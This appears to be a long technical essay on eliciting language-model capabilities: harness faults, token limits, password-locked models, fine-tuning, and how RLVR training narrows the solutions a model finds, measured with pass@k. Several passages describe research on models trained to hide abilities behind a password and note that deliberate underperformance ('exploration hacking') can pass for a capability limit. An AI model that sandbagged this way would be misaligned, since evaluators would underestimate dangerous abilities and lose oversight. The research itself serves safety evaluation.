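A harness is the software that presents a task to a model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model sees next. Its faults can look like failures of the model. METR's 2024 guidelines describe a browsing tool that doesn't display a part of a web page needed for the task, and summaries of earlier steps that omit important information. A model that fails under these conditions may succeed with a better harness and the same weights.

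A tester who sees only the final score could easily blame such failures on weak reasoning. If a new harness raises the score, the tester needs further runs, adding one feature at a time, to find out which feature made the difference.

Comparisons between models are easier to interpret if all the models use the same harness. But to estimate the competence ceiling, evaluators should give each model the harness that suits it best. METR accordingly tells evaluators in its guidelines to use the highest-performing version they have.

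Changing the software used to run tests doesn't always change the results much. When METR (2026) moved its time-horizon tests to new infrastructure and added more tasks, the new estimates generally stayed within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals can be wide, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has presented even very high scores as lower bounds on a model's ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested OpenAI's models without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, so those guardrails cannot explain the older model's failures. This makes the failures better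 evidence of a limit on the model's ability than failures by the public version would have been, though a better harness might still have changed the result.

### Answers cut off before they finish

The output limits that lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score on OracleLadder can affect other tests too. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models the same 150 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and allowed 2,048 tokens per answer. The Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 attempts, and the DeepSeek models in 5 of 300. On 150 multiple-choice questions with the same limit, no model ran out.

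Yang and Hou then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models. All five unfinished attempts now reached an answer, and an automatic scorer marked three correct and two wrong. The higher limit therefore fixed three of the failures, while the other two had a further cause.

Grading had a larger effect on the comparison between the two groups of models. With a 2,048-token limit, the automatic scorer put the Qwen models 7.9 percentage points ahead on MATH. Yang and Hou had three other language models review 164 MATH answers that the scorer had rejected, including some that DeepSeek gave under the longer limit. The reviewers unanimously accepted 118. After this correction, the DeepSeek models were 6.9 points ahead at the 2,048-token limit.

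Yang and Hou caution that the reviewers saw a larger share of DeepSeek's failures than of Qwen's. But 49 of the 53 unreviewed Qwen failures had no final answer, and accepting the other four answers would change the comparison by less than one point.

The unfinished answers could matter much more, because Yang and Hou did not rerun the Qwen models on MATH with the longer limit. If three-fifths of Qwen's 49 unfinished answers had turned out correct, as three of DeepSeek's five did, DeepSeek's lead would have shrunk to a little over one point. Five cases are far too few to predict that share, so it is still uncertain which group would score higher.

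### Models with a known hidden ability

Testers cannot tell how much of an ordinary model's ability their elicitation has missed, because they don't know the model's true ceiling. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Each model's score with the password gave its ceiling. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning the model without the password, and compared the result with that ceiling.

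For coding, they locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that, without the password, it wrote programs about as badly as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B. They also locked models on MATH problems, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on the tasks with long answers. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

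The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often gave wrong answers, the locked models performed better than Llama 7B but often far below their own best possible performance. Adding more demonstrations did not close this gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

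Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can fail to recover a model's full ability. On explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers left the model well below its ceiling, while fine-tuning on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close. A tester who had only the reference answers would have underestimated the model's ability, probably because those answers were hard for it to imitate.

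Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area, which often restored performance in other locked areas too. Training on one group of MATH problems restored performance on the rest, and training on either coding or mathematics helped with the other. On MMLU, how far the recovery spread varied by subject. Skills locked with different passwords also recovered together, though those models were less securely locked to begin with. Demonstrations from an area that had never been locked did little to restore performance in the locked areas.

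Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but not supply one. In one method, the model generated 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well on MATH, because a model imitating Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from. When they locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, even though the ability was still there. A failed attempt at reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of a knowledge gap unless the model was already succeeding sometimes.

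How an ability became hidden affects how much training it takes to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. They taught some models all the functions before training them to hide half, and trained others to hide half from the start. The second group eventually recovered the hidden functions, but needed two to four times as many demonstrations as the first.

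Natural failures may be harder to repair than these artificial ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models specifically to do the tasks well with the password, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to recover. The weak answers were also imitations of strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. An ordinary model that never uses a skill may not offer one, so the success of a single demonstration is probably close to a best case.

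### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

A password-locked model can reach its ceiling without learning anything new. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that with an ordinary model, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability or restores one that earlier training removed. Fine-tuning might also teach the model an ability it never had. A failure was a knowledge gap if fine-tuning fixed it by teaching the model something new, but not if it revealed an ability the model already had.

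Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the ability itself. For example, if the task is to translate French words into English, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

The same rule can apply to training examples. Suppose the testers fine-tune model A, which lacks Pick's theorem, on one worked solution that uses the theorem. If A then solves new polygon problems, the result shows only that A can learn the theorem, because the example contained it. Model C would probably improve after the same training, although it may have had the theorem all along. When "light training" is part of a test for a knowledge gap, the examples therefore have to leave out the fact or skill being tested.

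That is easy to arrange for one theorem but hard for a broad skill such as programming, because any good example shows some of the skill. For broad skills, testers have to rely on four main kinds of indirect evidence.

#### The number of examples

A single program cannot contain everything a model needs to solve thousands of different coding problems. If fine-tuning on one program raises performance on all of them, the model must have had most of the skill already. This argument only works when the skill requires much more information than the example contains. One or two examples can fully convey a simple rule, so learning such a rule quickly is little evidence that the model already knew it.

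A model that needs many examples isn't necessarily learning something new either. The locked models needed hundreds of demonstrations on MMLU to recover an ability they were known to have. The number needed can also change with the quality and format of the examples, so no fixed number separates revealing an existing ability from teaching a new one.

#### The number of parameters changed

Training only a few parameters leaves less room to store anything new. For example, testers can leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a "soft prompt", a short sequence of numbers that the model receives as if it were text. A large improvement from such limited training suggests that the model already had most of what it needed.

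Even a small change can hold a fact. A soft prompt 20 tokens long, with 4,096 numbers per token, has 81,920 trainable numbers, which is more than enough to store Pick's theorem. Changing many parameters doesn't show that the model was taught something, because ordinary fine-tuning may adjust every weight just to stop the model refusing. The method is most useful for broad skills, and testers should compare the size of the change with the amount of information the skill requires.

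#### Transfer to other tasks

Transfer to a second task is stronger evidence that the model already had the ability when the training examples could not have taught that task. In the locked models, coding demonstrations restored performance on both coding and MATH problems, even though they contain very little of what a model needs for MATH. Improvement on new problems of the same kind is less convincing, because a model that has just learned long division can also divide numbers it has never seen.

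A lack of transfer is harder to interpret. In the locked models, one general habit of answering badly affected several skills, so removing it helped all of them. If a model fails at one type of problem because of a narrow habit, training that removes the habit may not improve its performance on other problems, even though the training taught it nothing new.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a dilemma in choosing training tasks. If they closely resemble the test tasks, the training may teach the model to do the test. If they differ, the training may not correct the behaviour that lowers the test score. Testers can try both kinds of training set, but if the model improves only with the closely matched set, that set may have taught it to do the test, or the other set may have failed to correct the behaviour.

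#### Comparison with a model that lacks the skill

Testers can also give the same training to a second model known to lack the skill. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught the skill. If only the first improves, that model probably already had something the second lacked.

The password experiments contain a rough version of this comparison. Before locking the DeepSeek model, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model's answers on about 380 coding problems, a tenth of the set. Pythia-1B remained much weaker at coding, whereas one demonstration often restored most of the locked model's performance, so the demonstrations are unlikely to have taught the locked model to program. But Pythia-1B is also much smaller than the DeepSeek model, and may learn more slowly for that reason alone. The best control would have the same size and design as the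 tested model, and similar training except in the skill in question.

Even a perfect control cannot fully settle whether a model already had a piece of knowledge, because the model may have had only the background needed to learn it quickly. Model A might know enough geometry to learn Pick's theorem from one example, while a control that knows no geometry learns nothing from it. The comparison would wrongly suggest that A already knew the theorem.

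Together, these tests can give strong evidence that a model already had some abilities. If a few examples restore a broad skill, the improvement extends to tasks the examples could not have taught, and a well-matched control does not improve, then the examples probably did not teach the skill. For a single fact or a short method, it is better to check whether the examples contain it. There may be no sharp line between these cases. If a model already knows nine of the ten steps in a method and learns the tenth from one example, its improvement reflects both existing ability and new learning.

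Whether examples reveal a skill or teach it hardly matters for some purposes, such as assessing risk. METR's guidelines are meant for estimating what a model can do after a moderate amount of improvement, because somebody might steal the model and fine-tune it, or find a better way to use it. If ten examples are enough for a model to show a dangerous skill, the risk is the same either way. The difference matters more to a developer choosing a repair. If a few examples reveal a broad skill, a small amount of fine-tuning may fix many failures at once, while missing facts have to come from training data or from a source the model can consult.

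### When failed elicitation sets an upper limit

A score normally gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but safety evaluators often want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. Redwood Research therefore treats elicitation as a way to set an upper bound, and separates two risks. The first is that other people will get better performance from the model than the evaluators did. Evaluators can address this by using a team at least as skilled and well resourced as the people they are worried about, and by repeating the test as public methods improve.

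The other risk is that the model will do better in real use than it did in the test. During the test, it may have refused, for example, or imitated what a person would do when another approach would have worked better. Fine-tuning can rule this out only if the same behaviour appears on the training tasks, the training penalises it there, and the penalty removes it. Redwood Research gives reasons to doubt each condition.

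If evaluators have only a few tasks, the behaviour may never appear in training. For example, if they have ten tasks and train on five, a problem that affects only one of the other five will go uncorrected. A random split makes this less likely when there are many tasks, but evaluators rarely have many examples of a dangerous activity.

The training may also reward the wrong thing. Human demonstrations cannot show a strategy that people don't know, and they may replace a strategy that suits the model better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Training those agents to work more like people could make them worse. If the evaluators train on human ratings instead, the raters have to be able to recognise good work.

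Even with the right signal, developers may do too little training to change the behaviour, because good demonstrations are expensive. Such training may also be unable to improve some abilities. Redwood Research gives the hypothetical example of a model that learns from experience over a month of use. This ability might develop from training on much shorter periods, and developers might have no way to train it directly.

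Password-locked models can test some of this reasoning, but only up to a level of performance that testers have already seen. If a model has an ability that nobody has elicited, testers have no known score to compare the result with. *Exploration Hacking* demonstrates that deliberate underperformance can also look like a limit on a model's ability. Redwood Research concludes that the effectiveness of elicitation is "a messy empirical question", although it considers simplified versions of the argument acceptable for now if developers state their assumptions clearly.

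These conditions are hardest to meet on tasks that no program can score. METR has begun to include such tasks in its evaluations, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models may lack the judgement that good designs require, but testing this by fine-tuning would take a lot of expert time. Experts would have to write good designs for the models to imitate, or rate attempts until they found some good enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

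## Has training removed solutions that the model could reach before?

To answer this, testers need a checkpoint of the model from before the training. They sample it and the trained model equally often on the same problems and look for problems that only the older checkpoint solves. Each of these may be an exploration gap. Researchers have mostly run this comparison on open models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many of those models lost solutions but often gained others, and some of the apparent losses and gains were due to chance.

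### Comparing two checkpoints

The comparison produces a pass@k curve for each checkpoint. If the trained checkpoint scores higher at small k and the earlier one scores higher at large k, training has made some solutions more reliable and others harder to find.

The pass@k curves show only the net effect of training. If a model loses 20 solutions and gains 20 others, its pass@k stays the same, so testers also need to compare the lists of solved problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) calls problems that only the base model solves "forgotten" and those that only the trained model solves "newly solved". *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) calls the same groups "support shrinkage" and "support expansion".

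Both checkpoints need the same verifier and enough tokens to finish their answers. Reinforcement learning often changes the length of a model's answers, so a tight token limit can distort the comparison. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. On a group of problems where the trained models did better with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they were right 68% of the time at that limit, compared with 44% for the starting models. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models were right 80% of the time.

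A tight token limit can also make solutions look lost when the model can still reach them. At about 2,000 tokens, one model that Yang examined finished 98% of its answers before reinforcement learning but only 65% afterwards, because training had made its answers longer.

### Losses and gains by chance

Suppose a problem has a 0.5% success rate at both checkpoints, so training has changed nothing. In 256 attempts, each checkpoint has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once and a 28% chance of missing it. About 20% of the time (0.72 × 0.28), the old checkpoint solves it and the trained one misses it, which looks like a loss. The reverse is equally likely and looks like a gain. A benchmark with 100 such problems would show about 20 apparent losses and 20 apparent gains on average.

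Testers should therefore compare the losses with the gains. If only chance is at work, a problem that only one checkpoint solves is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Twenty losses and 18 gains are no evidence of a change. Chance is a very poor explanation for 20 losses and 2 gains, because it would produce such an uneven split only about once in 8,000 comparisons.

Real losses can occur alongside real gains, so equal numbers don't prove that nothing was lost. To check a particular problem, testers can count how often the old checkpoint solved it. If the success rate hasn't changed and the two checkpoints have c successes between them, the chance that all c came from the old one is roughly 1 in 2^c. A single success before training and none afterwards is therefore weak evidence of a loss. Model C's old checkpoint solved the polygon problem in 9 of 200 attempts and its trained version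 in none, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 times.

In a long benchmark, even some convincing losses will be due to luck, so testers should draw fresh samples for the problems they have flagged. In Yang's tests, with eight attempts per problem, 18 of the trained models had 392 successes on physics problems that their starting models missed, while the starting models had 457 successes on problems that the trained models missed. Yang then rechecked 121 of the trained models' apparent gains. The starting models solved 87 of those problems when given 56 more attempts, and another 22 gains disappeared when Yang generated the answers again. Nine more were due to how the answer was written, leaving three gains.

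*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The base model got 29 school maths problems wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but the model got them right after reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled the base model 64 times on each of these problems, it solved all 29.

### What Yue and colleagues found

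Yue and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of the checkpoint comparison. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with RLVR-trained versions on six benchmarks. They also tested programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with images. In the programming and image tests, the earlier checkpoints had already been through instruction tuning or similar training, so the comparison measured only the effect of the reinforcement learning that followed.

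With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. But as the number of attempts per problem, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

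Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, which testers often include to show a base model how to answer. Omitting them may have exaggerated the trained models' lead at small k, but it cannot explain why the base models led at large k.

The lists of solved problems also suggest losses. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. A published list covering part of a programming benchmark shows four losses and one gain. Neither result alone rules out chance. If losses and gains were equally likely, even a split of four to none would occur in one direction or the other one time in eight. The combined total of eight losses and one gain is stronger evidence, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

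Yue and colleagues also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training. They trained it on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others from the same set and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
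| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 percentage points, a net loss of about 43 problems. Chance probably doesn't explain a drop that large, because random gains would have offset most of the random losses. On MATH500, the net loss was only about four problems.

Most of the fall came after step 150, when pass@1 had made most of its gains. In a separate comparison of six RLVR algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test problems. RLVR therefore doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve, even in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

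#### Varied answers and lucky guesses

Training tends to make a model's answers less varied, but reduced variety at the sampling stage explains only part of the loss of solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature (from 0.6 to 0.9 on one benchmark) until its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, matched the base model's. The trained model did slightly better at large k but still fell short of the base model.

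The base models might also have reached some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems they checked. They also asked a base model to answer the AIME 2024 problems without reasoning and removed those that it occasionally got right, because these might be easy to guess. The curves for the remaining 18 problems followed a similar pattern.

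#### Were the solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues claim more broadly that the base models could already produce all of the trained models' reasoning. They support this with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the text's tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, about as predictable as a coin toss.

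The researchers sampled 16 responses from each checkpoint for two AIME 2024 problems. The base model predicted the trained model's responses about as well as the more predictable of its own.

Two problems are a small sample for such a broad claim, and because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can hide a single unlikely but crucial step. In a 1,000-token solution, a crucial token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution. The perplexity results show that the base model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens in the trained model's solutions, but not that it could realistically have produced every solution.

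#### A comparison with distillation

Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled version scored much higher at every k. This shows that when training widens the range of problems a model can solve, the change can appear in pass@k curves. The result is not a fair comparison of distillation with RLVR, because only the distilled model received solutions from a much stronger model.

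### Do lucky answers explain the losses?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models credit for solutions they don't have. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's pass@k curve might therefore keep rising at large k partly because of luck.

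Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but an attempt counts only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning) are correct. If a model gets the right answer to a problem in 6 of 1,024 attempts, with flawed reasoning each time, its pass@1,024 is 100% and its CoT-Pass@1,024 is zero.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as in Yue and colleagues' results. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was especially large on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. If the judgements of the reasoning are right, some of the apparent losses on these exams are problems that the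 base model had answered correctly only by luck.

Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect RLVR to improve reasoning, even though it rewards only the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Sound attempts score 0.64 above that on average and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more likely overall.

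This argument doesn't rule out exploration gaps. It concerns the total probability of sound reasoning on the training problems, so training could favour one sound method and suppress another. Model C's coordinate method works when a problem lists the corners. Rewarding that method would be consistent with the theorem but could leave C unable to solve problems that give only counts of grid points.

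The results also depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used a model with 8 billion parameters and ran it several times on each solution. If the judge occasionally approves flawed reasoning, some lucky answers will still count as successes. It might also reject sound reasoning that is badly written, which could unfairly lower a base model's score. The trained model still scored well when a solution counted only if the judge approved its reasoning in every run, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain its success.

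RLVR improved CoT-Pass@K less on other benchmarks. The base model could already solve many MATH-500 and AMC23 problems within a few attempts. On Minerva, CoT-Pass@K did not improve. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used maths problems with integer answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and more varied answers.

Luck cannot explain Yue and colleagues' programming results either, because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by chance. Lucky answers probably account for some losses on exams such as AIME, but not for the whole pattern.

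### Would longer training help?

Another reply, made by Liu, Diao and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, is that the experiments ended too soon. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model had begun to explore. A method that combines several unfamiliar steps might appear only after long training on varied tasks. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run on mathematics cannot rule that out, although it shows that more training of the same kind can make losses worse.

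ProRL's gains were largest where the starting model was weak. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the example of puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL researchers found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Both sides' results could be right, because training can teach a model to solve unfamiliar puzzles while making it lose some mathematical solutions.

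*RL Grokking Recipe* also provides a clear example of a new ability. It introduces a family of artificial problems that require an unfamiliar strategy. Qwen3-4B never fully solved any of them, even with 128 attempts at each, but it solved them all after reinforcement learning in several stages. The test set had 100 problems, so 12,800 failures would put the original average success rate below about 0.02%, and sampling luck cannot explain a rise from there to 100%. But the training problems came from the same family as the test problems, so the result doesn't show how often RLVR adds abilities on ordinary benchmarks.

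Yang tested a later version of the ProRL model on physics problems. When answers were capped at the token limit used in its training, the model's entire gain came from finishing more of them within the limit. Across the models in the study, the number of training steps barely correlated (0.13) with the number of problems they newly solved with some reliability. This is evidence against a general benefit from longer training in physics and mathematics, but Yang did not test the kinds of puzzles on which ProRL reported its clearest gains.

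### Gains after training with wrong drafts

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports an RLVR method that raised pass@k even at k = 1,024. Mathstral-7B was trained on about 8,800 maths problems, and each training prompt included a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. Deng argues that this made the training tasks more varied while still requiring Mathstral to find its own solutions. The test prompts did not include wrong solutions.

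Deng took 2,048 samples per problem and averaged the results over two random seeds. The table gives pass@1,024 on two AIME exams, both held after the models' training data cutoff. The "native" prompt is Mathstral's usual chat format. The "training" prompt is the format used during reinforcement learning, with the draft left blank.

| Model | Prompt format | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
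| Original Mathstral-7B | Native | 58.4% | 62.7% |
| Original Mathstral-7B | Training | 64.2% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary RLVR | Training | 66.9% | 61.6% |
| RLVR with wrong drafts | Native | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| RLVR with wrong drafts | Training | 72.6% | 71.7% |

Deng mainly compares the original model, using its native prompt, with the model trained on wrong drafts, using its training prompt. The trained model scored 14.2 percentage points higher on AIME 2025 and 9.0 points higher on AIME 2026. Of the 60 problems, 13 were solved only by the trained model and 2 only by the original. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. This result directly challenges the claim that RLVR can only make existing solutions more reliable.

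The gain depends heavily on the prompt. It shrinks to about 3 percentage points on each exam if both models use the native format. If both use the training format, it is 8.4 points on AIME 2025 and 16.2 on AIME 2026. On AIME 2024, the advantage disappears, with three gains and four losses, and the original model is ahead at k = 1,024. Deng gives that exam less weight because the models may have seen it in training.

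Some of the gains are also weaker than they look. On one AIME 2025 problem, pass@1,024 rose from 0% to 84.4%. By the pass@k formula, that corresponds to an average of about three correct answers in 2,048 samples, and random guessing would produce about two. On an AIME 2026 problem, pass@1,024 rose from 0% to 100%, which would require many more correct answers and is much harder to attribute to luck. Reading the successful solutions would show how many of the 13 gains are real.

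### Gains, losses and larger models

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked which problems it could solve at successive points in training. It began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, mostly early in training. But it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before, so pass@256 fell overall despite these gains. With one standard algorithm, pass@256 on the competition benchmark OlympiadBench dropped from 78.5% to 68.7%.

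Some gains are inevitable in such a comparison, because the base model will have failed some of these problems only by chance. Sampling the base model a second time shows how many of the apparent gains would have occurred without training.

Most of these results concern small and medium-sized open models. The mismatched-drafts result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model, the example in *RL Grokking Recipe* from a 4-billion-parameter model, and Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K results from a 32-billion-parameter model. In conference slides, Yue and colleagues extend their comparison to 72 billion parameters and describe a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, which was close to the leading reasoning models of mid-2025. They say their conclusion still held, but limit it to the RLVR methods then used by the open-source community.

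Newer studies of models with 14 to 32 billion parameters don't show a consistent loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-14B more reliable but able to solve fewer problems. The evidence is a fall in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3% on 30 problems, a difference of one problem, which could easily be due to chance. Yang compared the problems that only one checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model solved, and found a net advantage for the trained model of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy, which fell to 0.4 with a different grading method.

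*AuXSpec* (2026) found a much larger gain in a 27-billion-parameter model for writing program specifications. It compared the model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after further reinforcement learning. Out of about 300 problems, the model solved 33 within 256 attempts only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems in 8 attempts than it had previously solved in 256.

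The lead was still shrinking, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier checkpoint might have solved some of the 33 with more samples. But a single loss is almost no evidence of an exploration gap. The difference from the mathematics results suggests that the task and the starting checkpoint matter as well as model size. None of these studies compares checkpoints of a leading 2026 model, so they don't show how many solutions such models lose.

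### When the earlier checkpoint is unavailable

Outsiders usually cannot run this test on closed models because the company offers only the finished version. They can sample it thousands of times and try many prompts, but they learn about only that checkpoint. If it never solves a problem, they can't tell whether it never had the method, like model A, or had it before training made it inaccessible, like model C.

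The loss of a solution then looks like a limit on what the model can do. That limit may be accurate for the finished version under the tested conditions, but it underestimates what the company could do with an older checkpoint. Somebody who obtained the older weights might also be able to do more than tests of the public version suggest.

An older public release is a poor substitute for the newest release's own base model, because the two releases may come from different base models. If the older release solves a problem that the newest one fails, the newest one is worse at that problem, but its base may never have had the solution.

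Outside testers could run the comparison without the weights if the company let them sample earlier checkpoints through its usual service. The company could also run the test itself and publish the numbers of losses and gains. Either way, the comparison would have to include checkpoints from more than one stage of training. A comparison like the one in *AuXSpec*, which starts after supervised fine-tuning, cannot detect solutions that the fine-tuning removed.

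## Why does reinforcement learning narrow what a model tries, and what restores it?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model samples during training. Each reward makes a common correct method more common, while a rare correct method may go unsampled for many updates and lose probability to the common one. The fixes with the best evidence so far either keep rare methods in training or stop training on problems that the model already solves.

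### One problem and two correct methods

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 60% of its attempts and by a rare one in 4%, and fails in the other 36%. Each update uses eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used RLVR algorithm, turns each reward into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that attempt:

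advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The rare method is absent from 72% of groups (0.96^8). A typical group without it has five successes by the common method and three failures. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failure gets −1.29.

In a simplified model, each of the three outcomes has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The update raises the common method's score, lowers the score for failure and leaves the rare method's score unchanged. The rare method still becomes less likely, because the three probabilities must sum to one. With a step size of 1, the common method goes from 60% to 79% and the rare one from 4% to 3.2%. If the next group has six successes by the common method and two failures, the rare method drops to 2.4%. Over the two updates, the chance that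 a group contains the rare method at least once falls from 28% to 17%.

When the rare method appears, it earns the same advantage as the common one. But it appears a fifteenth as often, so its score rises a fifteenth as fast on average, and in this example its probability still falls. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for an idealised model: as a method's chance of appearing approaches zero, so does its expected effect on the update.

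Early in training, the rare method can also become more likely. If the model fails 68% of the time, uses the common method 30% of the time and uses the rare one 2% of the time, reducing failures frees enough probability for both methods to gain. The rare method starts to become less likely roughly when the common method overtakes failure. This fits Yue and colleagues' training run, in which most of the lost coverage came after accuracy had nearly stopped rising. Real methods also share words and weights, so strengthening one may help or harm another in ways this example leaves out.

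The reward does not restore the lost variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once a model gives only correct answers, its expected reward is the same however it divides probability among them.

d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the effect with ModeBench, a benchmark of problems that have many correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. Across five kinds of problem and three RLVR algorithms, training made two correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B less likely to differ in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

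Leading models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 harder graphs correctly in all eight attempts at each, but found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. Without its earlier checkpoints, outsiders cannot tell whether training caused this. Repetition becomes a problem when a change to the task rules out the preferred solution. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed an option from a problem, such as one of the colours, models whose training had preserved several solutions were more likely to have another valid answer. Model C's reliance on coordinates caused a similar problem when a polygon question did not provide any.

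### When no attempt succeeds

GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, because every advantage is zero. The chance that a group contains at least one success is the model's pass@8, which is about 25% at a success rate of 3.5% and about 4% at 0.5%.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting rate matters by rewarding models for producing a particular film quote. They used each model as released and a "primed" copy that they had first fine-tuned to produce the quote more often.

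| Model | Released: before → after | Primed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
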